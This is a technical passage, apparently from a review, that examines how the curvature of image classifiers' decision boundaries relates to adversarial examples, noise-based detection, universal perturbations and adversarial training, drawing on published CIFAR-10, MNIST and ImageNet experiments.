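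*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) measured the curvature of the surface that the data forms inside VGG networks. Curvature was similar in trained and untrained networks up to about half their depth, then fell sharply in the untrained ones and was almost zero in their final layers. This is the curvature of the data, not of the decision boundary, but it gives a reason not to assume that a trained network keeps its initial geometry.

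An easier test would use only trained networks and photographs. If selection causes the bias, curvature at the nearest boundary point should be negative more often for images further from the boundary. Under the two-value model, if the share of negative signs is 97 per cent at a typical distance, it should be about 85 per cent at half that distance and 99.9 per cent at twice it. Sorting the CIFAR-10 images by r and computing the share in each group would show whether it rises with distance.

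## What random noise reveals around adversarial examples

If the boundary bulges towards a photograph, an adversarial example just inside the bulge has the photograph's class on most sides. Random noise should then often move the adversarial example out of its wrong class, while the photograph keeps its label. Testing this prediction doesn't require second derivatives, so it offers a check on the Hessian-based sign test of Fawzi and colleagues.

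### What flat and curved boundaries predict

An adversarial example close to the boundary is unstable under random noise even if the boundary is flat. In the earlier CIFAR-10 case, the photograph is 0.2 from the boundary and the noise has length 2. DeepFool's overshoot of 2 per cent puts the adversarial example 0.004 beyond the boundary. If the boundary is flat, about 46 per cent of the adversarial example's noisy copies land back on the photograph's side. If the boundary bends around the adversarial example with a mean curvature of 0.1, nearly all of them do. In both cases, noisy copies of the photograph almost never lose its label.

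The share of noisy copies that return to the original label is more informative. For a linear classifier, this share can't exceed half, however many classes there are. The original class region lies on one side of the plane where the original and wrong labels' scores tie, and the adversarial example lies on the other. If a noise vector carries the example across that plane, the opposite vector, which is equally likely, does not. So a share above half means that the boundary bends around the adversarial example, at least at the scale of the noise.

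### Labels that return

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: the OverFeat network on ImageNet, a convolutional network on MNIST, and a linear classifier on MNIST. They added noise with between 1/32 and 32 times the variance of the adversarial perturbation, and drew 100 noisy copies at each level. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. But only noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation moved the adversarial images completely out of their wrong class.

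The linear classifier is a useful control because its boundaries are flat. Weak noise returned a larger share of adversarial images to the right class for the linear classifier than for the convolutional network, so a difference in stability can appear without any curvature. Strong noise also left a larger share in the wrong class for the linear classifier.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks that labelled 93.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 76.1 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. Attacks tuned to find the smallest perturbations reduced both figures to zero. Adding random noise to the attacked images, or compressing them, raised accuracy to about 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on ImageNet. If the decision boundaries were flat, noise could have raised accuracy to 50 per cent at most.

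A slight curve in the boundary is enough to explain this. On CIFAR-10, about 91 per cent of the images that were originally classified correctly recovered their label. If all these images behave alike, the effective-distance rule gives the boundary the curvature of a sphere with a radius about 21 times the length of the noise.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that the network's confidence was more sensitive to small changes at adversarial examples close to the original image than at natural examples. They measured sensitivity by the length of the gradient and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This is weaker evidence about the boundary, because a linear classifier can show a similar difference. Softmax makes confidence change quickly near the boundary and hardly at all far from it.

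### A noise test on the scores

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) tracks how noise changes the network's scores instead of its labels. Let y be the label that the network gives to an input x, and let z be any other class. As before, F is the score of z minus the score of y. The test averages the change F(x + η) − F(x) over many samples of noise η, then standardizes this average using the mean and standard deviation for natural training images with the same pair of classes. If the result exceeds a threshold for any z, the test flags x as adversarial.

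This average change is closely related to the mean curvature. For small noise,

F(x + η) − F(x) ≈ ∇F·η + ½ηᵀHη

The first term averages to zero. The second averages to ½σ² times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace equals (d − 1)‖∇F‖κ̄ plus the second derivative of F along the normal to the surface through x on which F is constant, where κ̄ is the mean curvature of that surface. For a linear classifier the average change is exactly zero, however close x is to the boundary, so closeness alone can't trigger the test.

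Roth and colleagues made their adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps towards a wrong label and keeps every pixel within a fixed limit. The limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. They set the thresholds to flag fewer than 1 per cent of natural images in a separate sample, with these results:

| Dataset and network | Natural images flagged | Adversarial images flagged |
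|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

They also checked whether the adversarial examples were closer to the boundary. Using DeepFool, they found an average distance of 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for natural images. The adversarial examples were slightly further away, so distance can't explain the detection rates.

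Roth and colleagues took flat slices through the input space to see the shape of the wrong-label regions. Each slice contained a natural image, its adversarial example and a random direction perpendicular to the line between them. Averaged over many slices, the probability of the true class was low in a wedge around the adversarial example and higher on both sides of it. They call such a region an adversarial cone. This average shows that the region is narrow in typical directions, but it can't show whether the tip is sharp or rounded.

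Part of the effect may come from the attack itself. PGD makes the wrong label's lead over the true one as large as it can within its limit, which drives F for the true class towards a minimum. Near a minimum, steps in any direction raise F, and the surfaces of constant F enclose the point. The test would detect this curvature even if the decision boundary further out had a different shape.

The test also compares adversarial examples with natural images instead of measuring the sign of curvature for each group. Roth and colleagues expected F to rise slightly even for natural images, because noise makes the classifier less certain. A rise would mean a positive trace, whereas Fawzi and colleagues found negative mean curvature. The detection rates are consistent with either sign for natural images, as long as F rises more for adversarial ones.

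Noise moved the scores towards the true class but generally didn't make it the top class again. Dziedzic and Krishnan did recover the true class with noise, probably because the attacks differed in how far they went past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a perturbation of length 1.7, about six times the average distance from a natural image to the boundary. The scores usually drifted towards the true class even with perturbations this large, and a small additional classifier that used the drift raised the wide residual network's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6 to 92.7 per cent. Adversarial examples that don't show this drift can also exist.

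### Persistence and the flat-boundary figure

An input's persistence is the largest noise standard deviation σ up to which at least 70 per cent of its noisy copies keep its label. Bell and colleagues find it by bisection, starting from one noise level that is too low and one that is too high. Requiring 70 per cent instead of all copies makes the measure insensitive to rare errors, which would take very many samples to find.

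If the boundary is flat and lies at distance t, a noisy copy keeps its label when the component of the noise towards the boundary is less than t. This happens with probability Φ(t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 0.7 when t/σ is 0.524, so the persistence is t/0.524, or about 1.9 times the distance. Ford and colleagues used the same relation with an error rate of 1 per cent.

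For a curved boundary, t gives way to the effective distance, and persistence is the smallest positive σ that satisfies

t − ½σ²(d − 1)κ̄ = 0.524σ

For an input 0.2 from the boundary in the input space of CIFAR-10, the equation gives:

| Mean curvature, seen from the input | Persistence |
|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.034 |
| +0.01 | 0.098 |
| 0 | 0.38 |
| −0.01 | no solution |

In the last row, no amount of noise makes 30 per cent of copies cross this patch, so other parts of the boundary determine the persistence. Two inputs at equal distances on opposite sides of a gently curved patch can therefore have very different persistences. But persistence also falls in proportion to distance when the boundary is flat, so a low value can't be interpreted without knowing t.

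### The MNIST results and their exceptions

In one MNIST experiment, Bell and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units. They attacked 200 images towards each of the nine wrong digits and compared the 1,800 results with 1,800 natural images. The adversarial examples were generally much less persistent.

They then compared networks of different sizes, using the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues and averaging over 300 natural and 300 adversarial images for each network. They divide each perturbation's length by √d, so an MNIST value must be multiplied by 28 to give the full length. The last column below, calculated from their averages, shows how far, as a share of the perturbation's length, the adversarial example would have to be past a flat boundary to have the measured persistence.

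| Network | Test accuracy | Perturbation ÷ √d | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial | Depth past a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 | 26% |
| No hidden layer, medium | 90.8% | 0.178 | 1.37 | 4.25 | 45% |
| No hidden layer, strong | 86.9% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 | 82% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 97.3% | 0.086 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 12% |
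| Two hidden layers of 200 | 97.6% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 12% |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | 95.9% | 0.09 | 3.33 | 0.027 | 0.6% |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 | 0.4% |
| Convolutional, 8 channels | 98.5% | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.052 | 0.9% |
| Convolutional, 16 channels | 98.9% | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.099 | 1.7% |
| Convolutional, 32 to 512 channels | 99.0–99.2% | 0.10–0.11 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.084–0.093 | 1.4–1.7% |

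(Regularisation is a penalty on large weights. The natural value of 3.33 for two channels is out of line with the others. A few images with a label that the network also gives to heavy noise could have raised the average.)

Bell and colleagues consider the low adversarial values in the larger networks consistent with more sharply curved boundaries. The last column weakens this interpretation for the convolutional networks, because a flat boundary would produce the same values if the attack stopped between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent past it. DeepFool deliberately goes 2 per cent past the boundary, and an attack that minimises the perturbation should also end close to it, so the MNIST values can be explained without any curvature.

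In the three networks without a hidden layer, adversarial examples were more persistent than natural images, by a factor of six with strong regularisation. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the large perturbations that these networks required. When all boundaries are flat, an example's distance to the nearest one is at least 0.524 times its persistence. With strong regularisation, the adversarial examples were therefore at least 6.4 from the boundary, after a perturbation of total length 7.8, which supports this explanation. They were deep inside the wrong class, so their stability isn't evidence about examples near the boundary.

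### The ImageNet results and their units

On ImageNet, Bell and colleagues attacked photographs of goldfinches, aiming at 28 other classes with several methods, including PGD. The averages are much smaller than on MNIST:

| Network | Perturbation ÷ √d | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0194 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

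If these persistences are standard deviations, noise slightly shorter than the adversarial perturbation would change 30 per cent of VGG-16's labels. That would contradict the finding, on many other networks, that images keep their labels under noise several times as long as an adversarial perturbation.

The likely explanation is that the table gives variances, which are the squares of standard deviations. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, a dissertation that includes the same experiments, gives two versions of the search routine. One returns a standard deviation, but the other draws noise with a given variance and returns that variance. The square roots of VGG-16's values are about 0.12 for natural images and 0.03 for adversarial ones. With those values, the noise that natural images tolerate is about eight times as long as the adversarial perturbation,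 which is similar to the result on MNIST.

A plot in the paper supports the same conclusion. It shows how often noisy copies of a goldfinch photograph and of an adversarial version keep their labels, at noise levels between 0 and 2. Bell and colleagues point out that the adversarial version loses its label at much lower noise levels. A persistence of 0.0146 is only about 0.7 per cent of that range, so if it were a standard deviation, both labels would typically start to change near the zero end of the plot, where the difference would be hard to see.

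This correction would make the effect smaller. By the printed values, natural images are 13 times as persistent as adversarial ones on VGG-16 and three times as persistent on AlexNet. If those values are variances, the factors are about 3.6 and 1.8. The MNIST values may be variances too, but many of them are near 1, where taking the square root changes little. For example, the value of 0.73 for natural images on the network with hidden layers of 200 would become 0.85.

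Even after the correction, the ImageNet results are harder to explain with a flat boundary than the MNIST ones. If the boundary were flat, an adversarial persistence of 0.03 would put VGG-16's examples only about 0.02 past it, after perturbations of length about 6. PGD and similar attacks move by fixed steps and don't search for the point where the label changes, so they would seldom stop that close. However, with 999 other classes, a third class could also have a boundary nearby. Bell and colleagues didn't report the distance from each adversarial example to its nearest boundary. That distance would give the persistence expected from a flat boundary, and dividing the measured persistence by the expected one would separate the effect of closeness from that of curvature.

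### Crossing the boundary

Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG-16 labels "indigo bunting", another bird. Persistence dropped sharply near where the label changed. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, because otherwise persistence would be about the same on both sides.

Persistence is also low where the line crosses a flat boundary, at t = 0. On either side it would be t/0.524, so its plot along the line would be a symmetrical V. A bulge towards the photograph instead makes persistence fall abruptly near the boundary and recover slowly past it. In the CIFAR-10 example with a curvature of 0.01, the bulge doesn't limit persistence on the photograph's side until the input is within 0.0045 of the boundary, and persistence reaches only 0.098 at a depth of 0.2 past the crossing.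 A sudden drop followed by low values therefore fits a bulge better than a flat boundary. However, the evidence is limited because Bell and colleagues show only two such lines, both from the goldfinch class on VGG-16.

Bell and colleagues next measured the angle at which two kinds of line cross the decision boundary: lines between two test images, and lines from a test image to an adversarial example. They located each crossing point by bisection, scattered 5,000 points around it with a standard deviation of one millionth, and attacked each point to find where it crossed the boundary. They took the direction in which these crossings varied least as an estimate of the boundary's normal. Both kinds of line tended to cross at a slant, though the adversarial ones were closer to perpendicular. They suggest that a slanted boundary may be related to vulnerability, which led them to try training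 gradients to follow the data.

Slanted crossings are expected even if the boundary is flat. In high dimensions, a line in a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, and only the shortest perturbation has to meet it at a right angle. The angles therefore suggest that the attacks didn't find the shortest perturbation, but they don't measure curvature. In a ReLU network, points this close together probably also lie on a single flat facet, which may be tilted relative to the smooth surface that the facets approximate.

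### The conjecture and the third class

Bell and colleagues conjecture from the drops and the angles that adversarial examples "appear to exist near regions surrounded by negatively curved structures", which fits the measured sign of the curvature as seen from the natural image. They add that the boundary there makes small angles with lines between data points. The sharp drops support the claim about curvature more directly than the angles do. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* goes further, conjecturing that sharp corners in the boundary lead to adversarial examples. It proposes testing this on artificial wedges formed by intersecting planes and leaves open whether curvature is a main cause of vulnerability.

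Bell and colleagues found that noisy copies of an adversarial example often receive a third label, neither the original nor the attacker's, so a bulge between two classes doesn't fully describe what happens under noise. In one goldfinch example, the original label was the most common over a short range of noise levels, but other labels replaced it as the noise increased. In two other ImageNet examples, it was never the most common. Under strong noise, a network may simply give the labels it gives to static, whatever the underlying image. But if weak noise also leads to a third class, part of the boundary that bends around the adversarial example must border that class, and the boundary's curvature can't be inferred from the part facing the original photograph.

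## Curved directions shared by many inputs

At the points Fawzi and colleagues measured, the decision boundary curved strongly in a few directions and was nearly flat in thousands of others. Many images share these curved directions, which helps to explain why a single fixed change can alter the labels of most images.

### Extracting the shared directions

Fawzi and colleagues picked 100 CIFAR-10 training images at random, found the boundary point nearest to each, and computed the most curved principal directions there. They collected these directions in a matrix and took its leading singular vectors, u₁, u₂, and so on. The first singular vector is the direction that best lines up with the whole collection, and each later one is the best among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Directions that recur at many boundary points therefore come earlier in the list than those specific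 to a single image.

They then tested the list on 1,000 validation images that had played no part in making it. At the boundary point nearest to each image, they computed

ρᵢ = |uᵢᵀPHPuᵢ| / (average of |vᵀPHPv| over random directions v)

where H is the Hessian of the score difference and P removes the component along the normal. A ratio well above 1 means that the boundary is much more curved along uᵢ than along a typical direction. For LeNet, the average ratio was far above 1 for the early directions, on a plot whose scale runs to 12. A hundred images are therefore enough to predict where the boundary will be unusually curved near images that the procedure has never used. Because of the absolute values, the ratio doesn't show which way the boundary bends.

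The first few directions look like Gabor filters (small patches of parallel stripes that fade at the edges) rather than objects such as cats or trucks.

### Noise and attacks inside the subspace

The first 200 shared directions span a subspace S of the 3,072-dimensional input space. Fawzi and colleagues added noise to validation images, either inside S or perpendicular to it. The noise ranged from about 5 to 35 per cent of a typical image's length. Noise inside S changed LeNet's labels far more often than noise of the same length perpendicular to S.

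They also measured what share of a perturbation's length lies in S, by projecting the perturbation onto S and dividing the length of the projection by the original length:

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (DeepFool) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient of the image, which approximates a small shift | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

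The figure for random vectors follows from the number of dimensions. The squared components of a random vector of length 1 average 1/3,072 each, so the 200 in S add up to about 200/3,072, and the projection has a length of about √(200/3,072), or 0.255. A lemma in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* shows that the projection falls short of √(k/d) by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−t²d/2). For a shortfall of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, this bound is about 4 per cent.

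Adversarial perturbations have a projection of 0.64, which is far above the chance level. This means that about 41 per cent of their squared length lies in 6.5 per cent of the dimensions.

This alignment would make noise in S more harmful even if the boundary were flat. If the normal has 0.64 of its length in S, noise of length 1 inside S typically moves the image 0.64/√200, or 0.045, towards or away from the boundary. Noise of length 1 outside S moves it only about 0.014. So with a flat boundary, noise inside S would have about the same effect as noise three times as long outside S. The noise experiment shows that the network is sensitive to noise in S, but it can't separate the effect of curvature from the effect of the normals' alignment with S.

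The two effects are hard to separate because curvature is the rate at which the normal turns. If the boundary has curvature κ in a principal direction, moving a short distance t in that direction tilts the normal by about κt along the same direction. Normals at different points on the boundary therefore differ most along the curved directions. A direction that is tangent to the boundary near one image can be a large part of the shortest attack on another.

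S may still help to tell images apart, even though the last row of the table shows that the difference between two images lies almost entirely outside it. Two photographs are typically about as far apart as the length of an image, so their difference inside S is about 10 per cent of that length. LeNet's average adversarial perturbation was 3 per cent of the image's length, and its component inside S was about 2 per cent of the image's length. Ordinary images therefore differ inside S by roughly five times as much as the average adversarial perturbation changes an image there.

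### A theorem on universal perturbations

*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., written in 2017 and published in 2018) explains universal perturbations using directions shared by many inputs. It compares a flat model of the decision boundary with a curved one.

In the flat model, the normals near most images lie close to a subspace of m dimensions. If they lie exactly in it and every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, there is a vector v of length at most √(em)/δ such that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of images, adding v or −v changes the label. A linear classifier with ten classes has m = 9, so for 80 per cent of images (δ = 0.2) the bound is about 25 times the distance to the boundary. With m = 100, it is about 82 times that distance.

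With two balanced classes and a flat boundary, adding v to every image moves one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, and −v does the reverse. A single vector can therefore change at most half of the labels. This limit doesn't apply where the boundary bends around an image along v, because the image reaches the boundary by moving along either v or −v.

The curved model approximates F, the other class's score minus the image's own, around the nearest boundary point z = x + r(x). A perturbation v takes the image to a point displaced from z by w = v − r(x), where

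F(x + v) ≈ ∇F(z)·w + ½wᵀHw

The model assumes that the label changes wherever this expression is positive, for every v up to some length ρ. (The printed definition has the inequality reversed, though the proof has it the right way round. It also leaves out the factor ½, so its κ is half the curvature as defined here. The bound below corrects for this.)

The theorem also assumes that the boundary has positive curvature along the same m-dimensional subspace for almost every image. Specifically, for at least a fraction 1 − β of the directions v in this subspace, the curvature must be at least κ throughout the plane containing v and r(x). In that plane, the boundary then lies inside a circle of radius 1/κ on the image's side. This condition is stronger than positive curvature at z alone because it must hold over the whole length of the perturbation.

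If every image is at distance r from the boundary, the conclusion is that a single vector with length at most

√(2r/κ) + (2/κ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. The proof runs as follows:

1. Draw v at random from the vectors of length ρ in the subspace.
2. The bend of the boundary brings it closer to the image by about κρ²/2.
3. By bad luck, v may also carry the image directly away from the boundary. In m dimensions, this movement exceeds ρ√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) with probability at most δ.
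4. The label changes if the gain from the bend is larger than r plus this movement, and the length in the theorem is enough to guarantee that.
5. Each image therefore changes its label for at least a share 1 − δ − β of random vectors. Averaged over vectors, the share of images that change is at least as large, so at least one vector must reach it.

The first term of the bound is the length needed when v is exactly parallel to the boundary. The second term allows for an unlucky random choice of v, and it shrinks as the shared subspace gets larger. The proof also implies that vectors drawn at random from the subspace will usually work, which gives a way to find them.

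*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* criticizes this theory because its curvature conditions refer to the nearest boundary point of an arbitrary input, which makes them hard to check, and because the subspace has to line up with the network's gradients. The first criticism applies to the curved theorem, whose condition must hold for almost every image, but only the flat theorem requires the alignment with gradients. The paper's own bounds depend on the distance to the boundary and on how much of the gradient lies in the attacker's subspace. They show that gradients concentrated in a few directions can be enough to allow small attacks from a fixed subspace, provided the gradients don't change too fast. Shared curvature is therefore one route to universal perturbations, but not necessarily the only one.

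### Random vectors from the curved subspace

To test the curved model on LeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the projected Hessians at the boundary points nearest to 100 CIFAR-10 training images. The leading eigenvectors of this average span a subspace S_c, which unlike S is chosen for positive curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the average curvature over random directions in S_c was clearly positive when the subspace was small. (Their formula doesn't divide by the length of the gradient, so the sign is meaningful but the size isn't comparable with other curvatures.)

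Random vectors from S_c changed nearly 85 per cent of LeNet's labels on validation images, and were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to change most labels. The standard algorithm for universal perturbations, which builds each one up from attacks on individual images, did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images, compared with 100 for S_c. Moosavi Dezfooli reports that vectors from a subspace built from normals, the approach suggested by the flat model, changed at most 65 per cent of labels.

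On ImageNet, he tested perturbations of length 2,000 on CaffeNet:

| Perturbation | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 10% |
| Random vector from 100 leading directions of the normals | 38% |
| The single most positively curved shared direction | 67.2% |
| Standard algorithm | 85.4% |

The comparison between the two middle rows is slightly unfair to the flat model, because it compares a random mixture of 100 directions with the single best one. The LeNet comparison is fairer. Moosavi Dezfooli could use only 200 images to find the curved direction, and he attributes part of the gap between it and the standard algorithm to this small sample.

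Starting from the perturbations and then examining curvature gives evidence that is at least as persuasive. The standard algorithm ignores curvature, yet when Moosavi Dezfooli plotted slices of the boundary along the perturbations it had found, the boundary bent strongly around the images. Slices along random directions were comparatively flat. He saw this on LeNet, CaffeNet and two residual networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-152. The slices show that shared directions of positive curvature aren't limited to older designs, though they don't give the mean curvature of residual networks.

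The subspace also explains some properties of universal perturbations. Random vectors from S_c are nearly perpendicular, so there are many unrelated universal perturbations. A network retrained to resist some of them therefore remains vulnerable to others. Several curved directions are nearly the same in LeNet and NiN. In most of the slices for VGG-16, the boundary was also positively curved along a direction computed for CaffeNet, which fits the finding that universal perturbations often work on networks other than the one they were made for.

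### Positive directions under a negative mean

A theorem that relies on positive curvature can hold even though the boundary's mean curvature is negative near almost every image. The mean is taken over thousands of directions, and an attacker needs only a few that are positively curved.

Take the earlier example of a boundary with 20 principal curvatures of +1, 51 of −1 and 3,000 of zero, and put the image at a distance of 0.2. By the κt²/2 rule, a step of length 0.63 parallel to the boundary has these effects:

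| Direction of the step | Curvature | Effect on the gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of the 20 positive directions | +1 | closes it |
| A random direction | about −0.01 | widens it by 0.002 |
| Any mixture of the 51 negative directions | −1 | widens it by 0.2 |

If all images share the 20 positive directions, a vector slightly longer than 0.63 changes every label, provided it is parallel to the boundary near every image. When it isn't, the theorem allows for some chance of failure, which raises the bound to about 1.73 for 90 per cent of images. That is still much less than the length of about 11 at which random noise typically reaches a flat boundary at this distance.

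None of this depends on the negatively curved directions, so a network could have an even more negative mean curvature and be just as vulnerable to universal perturbations.

### The directions that identify a class

Jetley and colleagues argue that the shared curved directions are the ones the network uses to classify images. They examined networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, one class at a time. To study the class "frog", for example, they moved images of other classes to the boundary with "frog" and found the curved directions from the average Hessian there. Positive curvature here means that the boundary of the frog region bends around images outside it.

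They next took test images, moved each one along a fixed direction, and plotted the score for "frog" against the distance moved. These class-score curves have three notable features in NiN on CIFAR-10:

- Along a strongly positive direction, the frog score rises whether the network's input moves forwards or backwards. A deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes added to it becomes a "frog".
- Along a strongly negative direction, the score falls both ways, and frogs lose their label. This is the same geometry seen from inside the frog region.
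- The curves for different images have nearly the same shape. They are mostly shifted up or down.

The similar shapes suggest that the score is roughly a sum,

f(x) ≈ G(a) + K(the rest of x)

where a is the component of the image along the chosen direction. The second derivative in that direction is then G″(a), which doesn't depend on the rest of the image. This explains how so many images can share a curved direction: the network responds to the component a in much the same way whatever else the picture contains. It also explains why a universal perturbation tends to send most images to a few dominant labels, since each direction favours particular classes.

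The symmetry of the curves is less obvious, because a pattern and its negative look different. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of contrast. For example, a bird against a blue sky is still a bird whether it is darker or lighter than the sky. In MNIST, the contrast between digit and background always has the same sign, so the symmetry need not hold there.

To test whether the networks depend on these directions, the researchers projected images onto subspaces of the most positively curved, most negatively curved or flattest directions, and measured the networks' accuracy on the projected images. In many cases, a relatively small number of curved directions, whether positively or negatively curved, was enough to produce most of the network's decisions. The flattest directions contributed much less. Training and test accuracy were almost the same along the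 most curved directions, so the networks' reliance on them isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

Jetley and colleagues found that the more useful a subspace was for classification, the larger the share of DeepFool, universal and other adversarial perturbations that lay in it. When they restricted DeepFool to a chosen subspace, it found short perturbations only if the subspace also captured much of the images.

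The singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations give nearly the same ordering of directions as curvature does, without any curvature being computed. This is expected, because curvature is the turning of the normal, but it weakens the case for curvature as a separate cause. The experiments show that classification and attack use the same directions, but not whether the attack succeeds because the boundary bends or because the classifier responds strongly to those directions.

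### Removing the directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a robust classifier must suppress the shared positive directions. If Jetley and colleagues are right, deleting those directions from the input also deletes what the network uses to recognise images, and an attacker can still exploit any directions the network continues to rely on.

They tested this by shrinking ImageNet images and enlarging them again before giving them to AlexNet, which removes fine detail. They applied DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network to 2,000 test images, first at their original length and then at five and ten times that length:

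| Reduced width (pixels) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Labels changed, original length | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Reducing the width to 200 pixels defeats two-thirds of the attacks and lowers accuracy by two percentage points. But the attacks were designed for a network without the shrinking step, and most of them work again when they are made longer. Even at ten times their original length, the perturbations that survive the reduction to 100 pixels average only about 1.5 per cent of an image's length. An attacker who knows about the shrinking doesn't need the extra length. When Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to the directions that survive shrinking, the attack was as effective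 as before.

This is good evidence against defences that filter the input of a trained network. It is weaker evidence that accuracy and robustness must conflict. The projections show which directions a particular network uses, and a network trained differently might use others or respond less sharply to the same ones. Jetley and colleagues attribute the problem to how the network responds to its features, and conclude that a real remedy needs a "more insightful (and likely complicated) use of features". Their experiments change the images but not the trained network, so they don't test whether training can flatten the boundary along the shared directions while the network still uses them.

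## Whether flattening the boundary makes a classifier robust

Networks with strongly curved boundaries may tend to be easy to attack, whichever way the boundaries bend. Even if they do, reducing the curvature might not make a network harder to attack, because some other property could cause both the curvature and the vulnerability. Most of the evidence on both claims comes from adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

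### Curvature before and after adversarial training

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and trained them a little longer on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. They then plotted slices of the input space, each passing through an image and spanned by the normal to the boundary and a random direction. After the extra training, the boundary was further from the image and visibly flatter.

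Their numerical results are for the curvature of the loss, not the boundary. At 100 random test images, they computed the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian by comparing gradients a finite step apart. The extra training greatly reduced these eigenvalues on both datasets. But the loss's curvature can change without the boundary moving, so the plotted slices are the only direct evidence that the boundary became flatter.

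Another of their results gives indirect support. The cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and the loss's most curved direction averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it. In the two-class formula for the loss's Hessian, pH + p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ, the second term adds curvature only along the gradient. A linear classifier has H = 0, so its cosine is exactly 1. The rise to 0.90 therefore suggests that H, which determines the boundary's curvature, shrank by more than the second term did.

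A flatter loss also makes simple attacks almost as effective as elaborate ones. When each pixel could change by at most 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network was 38.0 per cent accurate against a one-step gradient attack, but only 0.2 per cent accurate against 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0 and 56.9 per cent.

### Curvature estimated from labels alone

Sun measured the curvature of the boundary itself in many networks, using only their output labels. The method runs alongside an attack that moves from one boundary point to another that is closer to the image. Many circles pass through both points, and each has a point nearest to the image. These nearest points form a curve, and a binary search finds where it crosses the boundary. The circle whose nearest point lies at that crossing gives the curvature.

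Sun uses the distance from the image to the first boundary point as the unit of length, so the result is the curvature multiplied by that distance. For CIFAR-10 networks of the same design (WideResNet-28-10), at distances between 1 and 2, the typical values were:

| Attack the network was trained to resist | Accuracy under attack | Curvature × distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.53 |
| Limited Euclidean length | 66.4% | 0.17 |
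| Limited Euclidean length | 78.8% | 0.036 |
| Limited Euclidean length | 83.7% | 0.044 |
| Limited change per pixel | 54.9% | 0.15 |
| Limited change per pixel | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| Limited change per pixel | 59.6% | 0.18 |
| Limited change per pixel | 67.7% | 0.048 |

(Sun reports average logarithms without giving the base. It can't be 10, because some ImageNet averages exceed 3 even though Sun discarded all curvatures above 1,000. The table assumes natural logarithms.)

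All the robust networks had flatter boundaries than the ordinary one, by factors of about 3 to 15. On ImageNet, three adversarially trained networks had boundaries 11 to 22 times flatter than an ordinary ResNet-50's, at distances between 30 and 40. But the most robust network in each group didn't always have the flattest boundary, and a network with 54.9 per cent accuracy had a slightly less curved boundary than one with 59.6 per cent.

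Sun's data also include a case where the flatter boundary is easier to attack. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, at distances between 1 and 2, untargeted attacks followed a boundary about three times flatter than targeted attacks did, yet most untargeted attacks make faster progress. Sun concludes that curvature isn't a simple proxy for how easily an attack succeeds.

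These estimates have no sign, so they support a link between bending and vulnerability across networks, but not between negative curvature in particular and vulnerability. The link is also weak for networks trained to withstand common image corruptions instead of attacks. Their boundaries were only about 1.4 to 1.7 times flatter than the ordinary ResNet-50's at the same distances.

### Bounds from a quadratic model

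To explain why low curvature might cause robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss ℓ near an image x by a quadratic function:

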